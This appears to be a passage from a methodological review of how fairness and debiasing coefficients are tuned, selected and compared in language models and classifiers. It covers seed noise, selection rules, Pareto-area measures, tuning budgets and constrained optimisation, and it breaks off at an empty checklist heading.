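| Swapping gendered words in the training text | 63.94 ± 1.92 | No |
| More dropout (switching off random units in training) | 60.33 ± 1.92 | Yes |
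| INLP | 62.71 ± 1.94 | Yes |
| RLACE | 66.38 ± 1.89 | No |
| LEACE | 64.21 ± 1.91 | No |
| SentDebias | 64.88 ± 1.89 | No |

All six scores moved towards 50, but only two of their intervals do not overlap the original model's. Requiring no overlap is a strict test, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. Combining the two margins of error instead gives a threshold of about 2.7 points. Swapped training text lowered the score by 2.9 points, just enough to pass. Dropout produced the largest drop, but it also cut RoBERTa's average score on a set of language-understanding tasks from 81.65 to 67.49. None of the intervals accounts for variation between training seeds.

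Chance affects scores much more on smaller test sets. With the 128 sentences that Lin and colleagues appear to have used, a score of 75 has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. The reversal in their grid was a difference of four stereotyped choices. If only four sentences had changed, all four would have moved in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

### A fairness trend that held up across seeds

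Results do not always vary widely when training is repeated. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, penalised models when their prediction for a person differed from the average for similar people. They tested the penalty with five seeds on two small datasets, one on rearrest after prison and one on mortality. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the split between training and test data.

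For predictions of rearrest risk, average unfairness fell from 4.61 ± 0.36 without the penalty to 0.098 ± 0.008 at λ = 10 and 0.017 ± 0.004 at λ = 100, where the ± values are standard deviations across seeds. This drop is too large to be explained by seed noise. Unfairness fell similarly on the mortality data, from 6.29 ± 0.61 to 0.146 ± 0.016.

In these experiments, the penalty could easily lower the unfairness score, because the score is based on the same quantity that the penalty reduces. The experiments are more like tests of the gender-equalising loss using its occupation score than tests of REG using word counts. Zhao and Ng also chose widely spaced coefficients.

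Smaller increases in λ had less clear effects even here. When the models predicted a full curve of rearrest risk over time, unfairness fell from 0.109 ± 0.032 at λ = 0 to 0.077 ± 0.027 at λ = 10. A researcher who did one independent run at each setting would see unfairness rise about one time in five.

### Which changes in the 2019 sweeps could be noise?

If single runs at the same setting have a standard deviation of σ, two of them will differ by less than 2.77σ in 95 per cent of cases. Ginjala and colleagues use this rule to decide when two single-run results differ. Nobody has published σ for the 2019 models, but dividing a published change by 2.77 gives the largest σ at which that change would still count as a difference under this rule. The table gives this value for changes in REG's fixed-window μ and in the co-occurrence bias of the gender-equalising loss.

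| Comparison | Change in measured bias | Largest σ, as a share of bias at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| REG, Penn Treebank, λ from 0 to 0.01 | −15% | 5% |
| REG, Penn Treebank, λ from 0 to 1.0 | +14% | 5% |
| REG, news articles, λ from 0 to 0.5 | −33% | 12% |
| REG, news articles, λ from 0 to 1.0 | +22% | 8% |
| Gender-equalising loss, λ from 0 to 0.01 | −7% | 3% |
| Gender-equalising loss, λ from 0 to 1 | −59% | 21% |

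In Zhao and Ng's unpenalised models, σ was 8 to 10 per cent of the average in three of four cases and 29 per cent in the fourth. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from different models and measures. If σ were 10 per cent here too, the full effect of the gender-equalising loss would clearly stand out from the noise, and REG's best result on news articles would narrowly do so. REG's margin is even smaller than it looks, because the lowest of several runs tends to be low partly by luck. The other four changes could be noise.

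The order of the results provides a check that does not require σ. If λ had no effect, all 5,040 possible orders of the seven co-occurrence scores for the gender-equalising loss would be equally likely. The scores fall at every step except the last, where they rise slightly. Only seven orders fall at every step before the last, so chance would produce one of them about once in 720 sweeps. The scores changed systematically with λ, though part of the change may reflect how often the model mentioned women.

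Bordia and Bowman say that REG should produce a fall followed by a rise. Fixed-window μ on the Penn Treebank has this shape, which chance would produce in 1.2 per cent of sweeps with seven settings. The news articles show it too, but their sweep has only five settings, and chance would produce the shape in 12 per cent of such sweeps. The WikiText-2 curve does not have this shape, and neither do any of the three infinite-window curves. This is moderate evidence that λ had a real effect on the Penn Treebank results, and little evidence about the other two corpora.

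Chance variation in the undebiased baselines could also explain the infinite-window results more simply. On the Penn Treebank, all six debiased models scored worse than the model at λ = 0, and on WikiText-2 all six scored better. Each set of six comparisons relies on a single undebiased run. If λ had no effect, that run would have the best score of the seven one time in seven, and the worst just as often. Retraining only the undebiased models a few times would show how unusual those baseline scores were.

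## Can the rule for choosing the coefficient decide which method wins?

The rule for choosing the coefficient can decide which method wins. A sweep produces several models, so researchers need a rule for picking one coefficient before they can report a result. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) compared four debiasing methods under seven such rules, and each method came out best under at least one. The paper studied classifiers, but the choice of rule also matters a lot in the 2019 sweeps of REG.

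### One sweep, four answers

The table applies five rules to Bordia and Bowman's seven Penn Treebank models. The last column compares each chosen model with the undebiased one on one measure, μ with the fixed window.

| Rule | λ chosen | Change in fixed-window μ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest μ, fixed window | 0.01 | −15% |
| Lowest μ, infinite window | 0 | none |
| Infinite-window slope β closest to zero | 0.1 | −14% |
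| Lowest infinite-window slope β | 1.0 | +14% |
| Lowest perplexity | 0.1 | −14% |

The first four rules all use a measure of bias, yet they give four different answers. Depending on the rule, REG lowers bias by about 15 per cent, has no effect or raises it by 14 per cent. The rule that picks 1.0 is hard to defend, because the bias has inverted at that value, but it follows literally from Bordia and Bowman's statement that reducing β implies debiasing.

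Considering perplexity as well as bias narrows the choice of λ to the Pareto frontier, the settings that no other setting beats on both measures. For fixed-window μ, the frontier contains only λ = 0.1, which has the lowest perplexity, and λ = 0.01, which has a slightly lower μ. For infinite-window μ, it contains λ = 0 and λ = 0.1. Researchers still have to choose between the settings on the frontier. With the fixed window, they would take 0.1 if they accept no rise in perplexity and 0.01 if they accept a rise of half a per cent.

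### The rules in use

Han and colleagues found five kinds of rule in earlier work. Some researchers take the model with the lowest loss, and others take the one with the highest accuracy or a similar score. Neither rule includes a measure of fairness, and both tend to favour small coefficients for a debiasing penalty. A third group chooses by eye from a plot, which is hard for others to reproduce.

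The fourth kind is constrained selection, which takes the fairest model that meets a minimum level of performance, or the best-performing model that meets a minimum level of fairness. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) give an example where these two versions favour different methods, in their paper on *fairlib*, a software package for comparing debiased classifiers. With a minimum accuracy of 0.7, INLP reaches a fairness of about 0.95 and FairSCL about 0.89. With a minimum fairness of 0.96, FairSCL has the higher accuracy, 0.53 against 0.49. The methods' accuracy-fairness curves cross, so each method is better over part of the range.

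The fifth rule picks the model with the lowest distance to the optimum (DTO). If performance and fairness both run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the ideal, the formula is

DTO = √((1 − performance)² + (1 − fairness)²)

For example, one model in the case study below has an accuracy of 0.681 and a fairness of 0.795. Its DTO is √(0.319² + 0.205²) = 0.379, which Han and colleagues write as 37.9.

The model with the lowest DTO is always on the Pareto frontier, because improving one score without worsening the other shortens the distance. But the formula gives equal weight to shortfalls in accuracy and fairness, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that users may not share this preference.

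DTO also requires a common scale, which perplexity and μ do not have, and two reasonable ways of rescaling them lead to different coefficients. For the Penn Treebank sweep, the ideal point could combine the lowest perplexity with the lowest fixed-window μ. Rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the sweep puts λ = 0.1 closest to that point, at a distance of 0.05, with λ = 0.01 at 0.40. Expressing each shortfall as a percentage of the undebiased model's value instead puts λ = 0.01 closest, at 0.6, with λ = 0.1 at 1.4.

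### Four methods under seven rules

The case study by Han and colleagues uses a classifier to predict which of 28 professions a person has from their biography on the web. Each biography also has labels for the person's gender and economic status, which depends on whether their home country is wealthy. Together, the two labels define four groups.

Performance is overall accuracy. The fairness score is based on true positive rates, such as the share of female surgeons from wealthy countries the classifier identifies as surgeons. Han and colleagues combine the gaps in these rates between groups into one number that gives extra weight to the professions with the largest gaps. Without debiasing, the classifier scores about 82 per cent on accuracy and about 58 per cent on fairness.

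INLP repeatedly finds directions in the text representations that reveal a person's group and projects them out. The number of rounds determines how strongly it debiases. The other three methods are adversarial. They train a second network, the discriminator, to predict the group from the classifier's internal representations, and train the classifier to make that prediction fail. ADV uses one discriminator, DADV uses several that must differ from one another, and A-ADV also gives the discriminator the correct profession. In all three, a coefficient sets the weight of the adversarial term in the loss, much as λ does for a debiasing penalty.

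For each method and rule, Han and colleagues selected a model on a development set (data reserved for such choices) and computed its DTO on the test set. A lower DTO is better, and the best result in each row is in bold.

| Selection rule | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up by at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
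| Highest accuracy, fairness up by at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down by at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down by at most 10 points | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

A-ADV wins under three rules, DADV under two, and INLP and ADV under one each. Choosing by fairness alone has the most drastic effect. It selects an A-ADV model with a fairness of 99.0 per cent and an accuracy of 37.9 per cent, and an INLP model with perfect fairness and an accuracy of 29.8 per cent. This INLP model treats all four groups equally but is useless. It probably labels nearly everyone a professor, since professors make up 29.9 per cent of the training biographies.

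Some of the other wins are less secure. Under the lowest-DTO rule, A-ADV leads DADV by one point, but the standard deviations of the two methods' accuracy and fairness are between about 5 and 8 points. The result also depends on the ideal point. If the ideal point uses the undebiased classifier's accuracy of 82 per cent instead of perfect accuracy, ADV wins among the same four models with a distance of 23.8, compared with 24.5 for A-ADV, 24.8 for DADV and 37.6 for INLP.

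The winner also depends on the data. Scoring the same models on the development set changes the winner under four of the seven rules, and INLP no longer wins under any. Its most accurate model had a fairness of 54.4 per cent there, compared with 62.4 per cent on the test set. Small groups may explain part of this difference. Judging by the training data, the development set contains about 34 rappers, including about three women from wealthy countries and perhaps no women from elsewhere. True positive rates for such small groups are mostly noise. But ADV, DADV and A-ADV each still win under at least two rules on the development set, so the choice of rule affects which method wins on both sets.

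Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, found a similar problem with image classifiers. They chose the undebiased baseline by DTO, with the best accuracy observed for each group as the ideal point. For debiasing methods, they preferred settings that improved accuracy for both groups, then settings that helped the worse-off group at the other's expense, and then settings that harmed both. The model selected for GapReg, a method that penalises gaps between groups, fell into the same one of these categories on validation and test data for only two of seven datasets. On test data, GapReg never improved accuracy for both groups, and it harmed both on five datasets.

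### Measuring the whole curve

Han and colleagues propose to compare methods without selecting a model at all. They plot each method's Pareto frontier, with performance on one axis and fairness on the other, and measure the area under it. They call this score AUC-PFC, and higher is better. They derive it from DTO. A line from the ideal point in any direction meets the frontier at some distance, and turning the line through all directions covers the region that the method fails to reach. (Their appendix gives this region as the integral of DTO over the angle, but an area requires half the integral of its square.)

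DADV has the largest area, at 44.5, followed by A-ADV at 44.0, ADV at 43.6 and INLP at 39.8. However, A-ADV has the lowest DTO and wins under more rules. Han and colleagues conclude that DADV is slightly better overall, but they give no margin of error for its half-point lead over A-ADV.

The area avoids the choice of a single point, but it depends on which coefficients the researchers tried. Suppose the sweeps of two methods produced these models:

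| | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, light | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Method A, medium | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Method A, heavy | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Method B, light | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Method B, medium | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Method B is at least as good as method A at both the light and the medium setting, but method A has the larger area. The area uses the highest accuracy available at each level of fairness, so it is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.66 for method A and 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.74 × 0.11 = 0.60 for method B. Method A wins because it includes a model that is wrong half the time, which few people would deploy. Without that model, its area is 0.585 and method B wins. A heavier setting of method B might have done just as well, but nobody tried one.

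Han and colleagues' partial AUC-PFC excludes unusable models by counting only the region that meets a condition, such as an accuracy above 0.49. With a minimum accuracy of 0.70, method A scores 0.060 and method B scores 0.069. The correction is sensible, but someone has to set the threshold, as in constrained selection, and another threshold may change which method wins.

The choice of metrics can also affect the ranking. Multiplying one scale by a constant multiplies every method's area by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, which is an advantage over DTO. Other changes of scale can alter the ranking. For example, reducing perplexity from 120 to 110 and from 70 to 60 are equal improvements in perplexity, but the first reduces average loss by 0.09 and the second by 0.15. The fairness score involves more choices, since Han and colleagues list nine published ways to combine results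 across groups and three ways to combine them across classes.

A frontier also leaves out bad coefficients, so a method that works at only a few coefficients can have the same frontier as one that works at all of them, even though the first is much harder to tune. On the Penn Treebank, the frontier omits λ = 0.8 and λ = 1.0, where fixed-window bias is higher than without debiasing. *FairPOT* (2025), on a method that adjusts a trained model's scores, plots values of λ that can give both worse performance and worse fairness than λ = 0. It includes them for transparency but does not select them, and it leaves the final choice of λ to whoever deploys the model.

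Finally, extra runs can enlarge a method's frontier but never shrink it, so a method with more runs has an advantage even if they differ only in their seeds. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) built frontiers for seven debiasing methods on tabular data from runs with different seeds, coefficients and other training settings. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were on one credit dataset. When frontiers are this close, a few lucky runs could determine which method has the largest area.

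### Area measures in 2025 and 2026

The name AUC-PFC does not seem to be widely used, but similar measures are common. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, use one for small classifiers that they train on the predictions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. One of their tasks is again to predict professions from biographies. Their methods include MinDiff, which penalises differences between groups in the distribution of predictions. They tried 17 coefficients for it, from 0 to 10.

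Xian and colleagues point out that a method can earn a large area through high accuracy alone, even if its trade-offs are poor where fairness is high. Their measure therefore gives more weight to models with small fairness violations and ignores those with violations above a cutoff. It also counts only accuracy above that of a classifier that always gives the most common answer, so a model that labelled everyone a professor would add nothing. They compute the area on test data using only the models on the frontier for separate validation data, which reduces the benefit of lucky runs.

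These changes address weaknesses but introduce new choices. Xian and colleagues mostly set the cutoff at the violation of the most accurate classifier in the comparison. Adding another classifier could therefore move the cutoff and change every method's score.

Other studies use hypervolume, the area between the frontier and a reference point at the bad end of both scales. They put this point in different places. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) converts both measures into quantities to minimise and uses (1, 1). *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) uses (2, 1) to favour fairness, which its authors consider harder to optimise than accuracy. *FairRF* (2026) takes the worst value of each measure in the comparison and adds 0.5, so including one very poor model can change every score. Areas from different papers are therefore comparable only if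 the reference points and metrics match.

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) scores each method's trade-off with two areas. The usual area is measured from the worst corner and is larger when a method's best models are better. The "inverted" area is measured from the ideal corner and grows when a method produces poor models, so lower is better. On two of four datasets, different methods win on the two areas. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, FairBiNN wins on the usual area, with 0.841 against 0.816 for the paper's own method, but loses on the inverted area, with 0.216 against 0.140. FairBiNN can reach very good trade-offs, but it also produces poor models at some settings.

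Moving the reference points hardly changed the rankings in that study, so the choice between the two areas mattered more than the exact position of the reference points. The inverted area would be a useful addition to sweeps of REG because it accounts for the bad coefficients that a frontier leaves out.

There is no need to compare the areas under two methods' trade-off curves when one curve is better throughout. *DSO* (2025) compares ways of debiasing vision-language models, which process both images and text, by plotting bias and accuracy at different debiasing strengths. For two of the models, Gemma-4B and Qwen-VL-3B, its own method gives the better trade-off across the plot. If one method's curve encloses another's, its area is at least as large from any shared reference point, so the choice of area matters only when the curves cross.

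### Do these results apply to text generators?

Han and colleagues tested adversarial and projection methods on classifiers, so applying their finding to debiasing penalties in models that generate text is an inference. They expect their framework to work with perplexity and with bias measures for word representations, but they did not test this.

Results from 2019 support the inference that the rule for choosing the coefficient can decide which method wins. When Qian and colleagues ran REG in their own model, the model's text had a co-occurrence bias of 0.381. Their gender-equalising loss scored 0.459 at λ = 0.1 and 0.218 at λ = 1. Suppose the rule is to take the lowest co-occurrence bias within a limit on perplexity, and that the REG run meets the limit. If the limit allows a 1 per cent rise in perplexity, the rule selects λ = 0.1 for the gender-equalising loss, and REG wins. If it allows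 a 3 per cent rise, the rule selects λ = 1, and REG loses.

On conditional co-occurrence bias, the rule makes no difference to the winner, because the gender-equalising loss beat REG at every non-zero coefficient tested.

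## How should the coefficient be tuned so that a comparison is fair?

In a fair comparison, researchers tune every method with equal effort, choose each coefficient by a rule they wrote down in advance, and measure the result with new random seeds and new data. Most of these precautions are needed because the best of several runs looks good partly by luck.

### How much luck is in the best run?

Suppose six coefficients have no effect on bias, and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of s. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of the six will be about 1.27s below the average, and the lowest of ten about 1.54s below.

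In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) report standard deviations that can stand in for s. They trained text classifiers with five seeds per method and measured how much the classifiers' accuracy differed between groups of authors. For tweets in two varieties of English, this gap had a standard deviation of 0.3 points without debiasing, 2.0 with the adversarial method DADV and 3.7 with the simpler ADV. The table shows how much the gap would appear to shrink if none of the settings had any effect.

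| Settings tried | Apparent gain | s = 0.3 points | s = 2.0 points | s = 3.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.27s | 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 0.5 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| 40 | 2.16s | 0.6 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 2.32s | 0.7 | 4.6 | 8.6 |

In the study, ADV reduced the average gap by 8.8 points, from 31.0 to 22.2. If someone tried 60 settings that had no real effect but whose results varied as much as ADV's, and reported only the best run, they would expect almost the same reduction. The published reduction is an average over five seeds, so luck affects it much less.

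The same calculation applies to REG. Bordia and Bowman tried six non-zero coefficients on the Penn Treebank, and the best lowered fixed-window bias by 15 per cent. If s were 10 per cent of the undebiased model's bias, the best of six coefficients with no real effect would appear to lower it by about 13 per cent.

Choosing the bias measure after seeing the results makes this worse. Two independent measures and six coefficients give 12 results to choose from, which raises the expected gain to 1.63s. The increase is smaller if the measures are related.

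### Setting the range

Each method needs its own range of coefficients, because the penalties have different scales. A logarithmic grid, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before, suits a coefficient whose useful size is unknown. A multiple of about three (0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and so on) is a reasonable start.

One way to make a first guess when choosing a grid of coefficients is to compare the penalty with the language-modelling loss before debiasing. If the penalty is 6.5 and the loss is 4.14, a coefficient of 0.006 makes the penalty term about 1 per cent of the loss, and 0.6 makes the two about equal.

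Researchers should then widen the grid until λ is clearly too small at one end and too large at the other. At the low end, bias and performance should be indistinguishable from those of several runs at λ = 0. At the high end, the model should perform clearly worse at its task. Perplexity alone may not show this decline, as was the case with the hidden-state penalties of Huang and colleagues, so researchers should also check whether the text still fits the prompt.

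Some published sweeps cover too narrow a range of coefficients, and a method will look worse than it is if its best coefficient falls outside that range. Bordia and Bowman, for example, tried no coefficient between 0 and 0.1 on the news articles, so they may have missed a better setting.

After this coarse pass, it makes sense to test more values near the best setting and wherever results change abruptly. These extra runs count towards the method's budget.

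### What counts as an equal budget?

The simplest rule is to give every method the same number of trials. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared eight debiasing methods for classifiers, but the number of trials varied by method. ADV had 60 trials, with coefficients from 0.001 to 1,000. Three methods that adjust the sampling or the loss had 40 trials each, with values from 0.001 to 10. All four therefore had about ten trials for every tenfold increase in the coefficient, and neighbouring values differed by roughly 26 per cent.

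Equal spacing is a defensible choice, and the extra 20 trials matter little. If no coefficient had any effect, the best of 60 trials would beat the best of 40 by only 0.16 standard deviations on average. On the tweets, the standard deviation of fairness for these four methods was between 0.5 and 1.75 points, so the average advantage would be at most 0.3 points.

The difference between one trial and 40 matters much more. The undebiased classifier and two methods that rebalance the training data have no debiasing coefficient, so the study did not tune them. If researchers report the best run of every method, such baselines lose by about 2.16s from luck alone. These baselines should get as many runs as the other methods, with different seeds or learning rates, or else every method's reported score should come from fresh runs.

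Some methods have several settings to tune. DADV has a second coefficient, and the same study used another 60 trials for it. A full grid with 60 values of each coefficient would take 3,600 runs. Random draws are more practical, because 60 draws try 60 different values of each coefficient, whereas an eight-by-eight grid tries only eight. A method with more settings should not get more trials by default, because being harder to tune is a disadvantage and an equal budget makes it visible.

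Runs also differ in computing time. In the 2021 study by Han and colleagues, training on the tweets took 36 times as long with ADV as without debiasing, and 109 times as long with DADV. The computing time for 60 ADV runs would therefore cover only about 20 DADV runs. On a set of biographies it would cover about 32, so the ratio between the two methods depends on the task.

Researchers can give each method the same number of tuning trials to find out which works better after similar tuning. Equal computing time is better suited to choosing a method when resources are limited. If the best method differs between the two comparisons, the paper should report both.

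The choice is especially important for editing methods, because trying another setting requires no training. Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 versions of each model, while few researchers could train a model 240 times to tune a penalty. If the errors were independent, the best of 240 versions would gain about 2.8 standard deviations from luck, compared with 1.27 for the best of six. Edits of one model share its training seed, so the actual difference is probably smaller.

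### The expected best result

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose a way to avoid committing to one budget. They plot the result that a researcher could expect from the best of n trials, for every n up to the number actually run. If V is the score of a randomly chosen setting and higher is better, the formula is

expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

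The sum covers every score v in the sweep, and the bracketed term is the probability that v is the best of n draws. Computing the curve requires no runs beyond the original search.

Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each of two sentiment classifiers, a logistic regression and a neural network. The logistic regression had the better expected result with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network had the better one with more. They also compared three ways of representing words across different training times. Fixed embeddings were best below two hours, a frozen pretrained model was best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning that model was best at ten days.

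Tang, Lee and colleagues proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that this estimate is biased, usually downwards. The formula allows the same run to appear twice in a draw, which makes the best result look worse. Their unbiased version averages the best result over sets of n different runs.

The table shows that version applied to two sweeps from 2019. Here the best result is the one with the lowest bias, and the percentages are changes relative to the undebiased model.

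| Non-zero coefficients tried | REG, Penn Treebank, fixed-window μ | Gender-equalising loss, co-occurrence bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4% | −40% |
| 2 | −10% | −53% |
| 3 | −13% | −58% |
| 6 | −15% | −59% |

The two columns come from different models and measures, so their levels are not directly comparable, but their shapes are informative. One randomly chosen coefficient achieves about two-thirds of the best result for the gender-equalising loss, but only about a quarter for REG. A Pareto frontier would not show this difference. Each point in these sweeps is a single run, so the curve is still affected by chance.

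### Fixing the rule and separating the data

Researchers should write down their rule for selecting the coefficient before they see any results, because Han and colleagues found in *Fair Enough* that the choice of rule can change which method comes out best. For a text generator, a workable rule would be to choose the setting with the lowest bias among those that raise validation perplexity by no more than 1 per cent, and to prefer the smaller coefficient when two settings' bias scores are within one standard deviation of each other.

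The coefficient should be chosen using validation data, and the reported score should come from test data. In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, Shrestha and Srinivasan did this carefully when they fine-tuned models to match target proportions of men and women in each profession. They used 146 professions for training, 34 for validation and 45 for testing, and the test sentences came from different templates.

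They rank the settings by the average improvement across male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced professions, divided by the spread between these groups. Of the two highest-ranked settings with sufficient overall improvement, they choose the one with the higher median. Other researchers could apply this rule exactly, but the spread is uncertain because the validation set has only seven balanced professions.

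Lin and colleagues describe a similar separation in their 2026 work on editing activations. They divided two bias benchmarks, StereoSet and WinoBias, into equal validation and test halves, and searched 20 combinations of settings for each StereoSet category. This is good practice, although the reported scores may not come from sentences kept separate from tuning. Halving a benchmark also widens the margin of error by about 40 per cent.

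StereoSet's religion category had too few examples to split into tuning and test sets (79, judging by the percentages), and the results show the risk of tuning without separate test examples. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B had a stereotype score of 56.9. With the forward variant of the edit, 15 of the 20 settings moved the score further from 50, and the average over all 20 was 59.5. Lin and colleagues adopted the best setting, which scored 51.4. That is 38 stereotyped choices out of 74, compared with 41 out of 72 before the edit.

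Cross-validation would help with such a small category. Researchers could divide the examples into five parts, choose the setting on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. They could also use the setting chosen on a larger category.

### Judging with a different measure

Tuning and testing on separate data does not help if the penalty, the selection rule and the final test all use the same measure of bias. For example, the gender-equalising loss at its lightest weighting gets an excellent occupation score but barely changes generated text.

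Shrestha and Srinivasan leave this problem open. Their basic training loss is identical to their bias score, and for equal proportions it removed at least 98 per cent of measured bias in three masked language models. Results on new professions and templates show that the change extends beyond the training sentences, but the paper leaves tests on free text to future work.

At least one measure should therefore be used for neither training nor selection. For a penalty on output probabilities, it could be co-occurrence bias in generated text. For a penalty on embeddings, it could be the probabilities of "he" and "she" after occupation words.

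### Repeating the chosen setting

Evaluating on separate test data removes the effect of a lucky choice of validation sentences, but not of a lucky training seed. A model that happened to turn out less biased because of its seed will usually score as less biased on new sentences too. That result is useful to anyone deploying that particular model, but it is little evidence about the debiasing method.

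Retraining the chosen setting with five new seeds, and averaging only those runs, removes the luck involved in selecting it. Shrestha and Srinivasan selected settings with seed 42, partly because earlier work had found that this seed often gives better results, and then averaged over five seeds that included 42. Their average therefore keeps a fifth of that luck, or about 0.25s if there were six settings.

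The neighbouring coefficients should be tested in the same way. If a coefficient is good, slightly larger and smaller values should usually be almost as good, whereas if its result was lucky, they will tend to be worse. If one value remains much better than its neighbours after several seeds, the effect is probably real, but the method will be hard to tune.

For a sweep of seven coefficients, including λ = 0, this takes 27 runs: one for each coefficient, then five with new seeds for each of λ = 0, the chosen value and its two neighbours. With five runs per setting, a difference between two averages must be about 1.5s to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. If s is 2 points, that means a difference of about 3 points, and detecting a smaller one requires more seeds.

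The paper should then report every run in the sweep, including failures. A full table lets readers apply a different selection rule and see how the results vary with the coefficient, which they can't do from the best run alone. Dodge and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that none reported everything on their reporting checklist.

### Replacing the coefficient with a target

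Researchers can also state the level of bias they want and let training find the coefficient. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend this for requirements that are not negotiable. In a debiasing setting, training would minimise the language-modelling loss while keeping the penalty at or below a limit ε. The coefficient becomes a multiplier that changes after each step:

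new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (penalty − ε))

Here η is the step size for updating λ. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and η is 0.5. If the penalty is 0.30, λ rises by 0.10, so debiasing gets more weight. If the penalty is 0.06, λ falls by 0.02. If η is 0, λ never changes, and the method is an ordinary penalty with a fixed coefficient.

Using a constrained method instead of a fixed coefficient can save many training runs. In one example, a network had to set half of its parameters to zero. Finding a suitable fixed coefficient took seven runs, while a constrained method can solve the problem in one. In another example, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. No fixed coefficient in the sweep came within one percentage point of this target, but the adaptive multiplier did so over a wide range of step sizes.

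Sometimes no fixed coefficient can reach the target. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which the loss is cos x and the penalty is sin x, for x between 0 and π/2. If the limit on the penalty is 0.5, the best solution is x = π/6, with a loss of 0.87. A fixed coefficient c gives the total

cos x + c sin x

This curve arches upwards between its two ends, so its lowest point is always at an end. When c is below 1, the minimum has a penalty of 1 and a loss of 0. When c is above 1, it has a penalty of 0 and a loss of 1. A sweep would jump from one extreme to the other and never find the compromise, however fine the grid. Some abrupt changes in debiasing sweeps could have a similar cause, though nobody has shown this for REG.

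Researchers could also make comparisons fairer by minimising each method's penalty while limiting the rise in average language-modelling loss to 0.01, which is an increase of about 1 per cent in perplexity. Every method would then have the same limit on how much it could worsen prediction, and differences in the scales of the penalties would not affect the comparison.

Researchers still have to choose the target and the quantity it applies to. For the gender-equalising loss, a limit of 0.10 means that the two words of a typical pair differ in probability by about 10 per cent. A limit on REG has no such clear meaning, and training could meet it by shrinking the embeddings without making the text any less biased.

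The update to the multiplier λ needs only the value of a bias measure, not its slope. Researchers could therefore base the update on word counts in generated text, which ordinary training cannot use directly. They would have to generate text repeatedly during training, and noisy counts would make λ fluctuate.

The step size η also needs tuning, and in the cosine example the multiplier worked only with added damping, which had to be strong enough. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) rejects adaptive multipliers because of their record of unstable training and failure to converge in deep learning. It uses a fixed coefficient but penalises only violations of a limit. For debiasing, the penalty term would be λ × max(0, penalty − ε), which becomes zero once the model reaches the target, but λ would still need tuning.

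Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a model that meets a limit on training data may exceed it on new data. Validation data, test data and runs with several random seeds are therefore still needed. The demonstrations above involve classifiers, so the method may not be as easy to tune for text generators.

### Adaptive loss scaling

When the target is the actual share of men and women in each profession in the United States, Shrestha and Srinivasan adjust the weights of different parts of the debiasing loss during training. They divide the loss for each group of professions by a running average of that group's loss. Losses of 0.27 for male-dominated professions and 0.04 for female-dominated ones would both become about 1, so the larger one would no longer dominate training.

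The table compares this with a uniform loss that treats all professions alike. Each cell gives the reduction in bias, followed by the rise in language-modelling loss on Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Uniform loss | Adaptive loss | Adaptive loss with language-modelling term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 64% / 7% | 66% / 20% | 60% / 7% |
| BERT-base | 65% / 7% | 67% / 17% | 67% / 10% |
| BERT-large | 61% / 15% | 60% / 56% | 65% / 28% |

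The adaptive loss reduces overall bias little or no more than the uniform loss does, and it worsens prediction much more. It mainly helps with female-dominated professions in the two smaller models. In DistilBERT, for example, it reduced bias for these professions by 57 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the uniform loss. Adding the language-modelling term brings back a coefficient, for which Shrestha and Srinivasan considered seven values from 0.001 to 1.

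The method also has several constants. One sets how quickly the running average changes, and three values were tried. The formula also weights each group by the size and stability of its loss, with a minimum weight of 0.8 or 1.0. The average validation losses reported before debiasing are all below 0.25, and at those losses the formula gives values far below the minimums. The hand-set minimums therefore probably determined the weights for most of training.

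A further constant, at most 0.00001, prevents division by very small numbers. It changes the result of the division by well under 1 per cent at those losses. BERT-large's language-modelling loss rose by 56 per cent with the constant and six epochs of training, but by 17 per cent without the constant and with three epochs. The shorter training is a more plausible cause of the smaller rise, so the stopping point also belongs in the tuning budget.

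### Checklist

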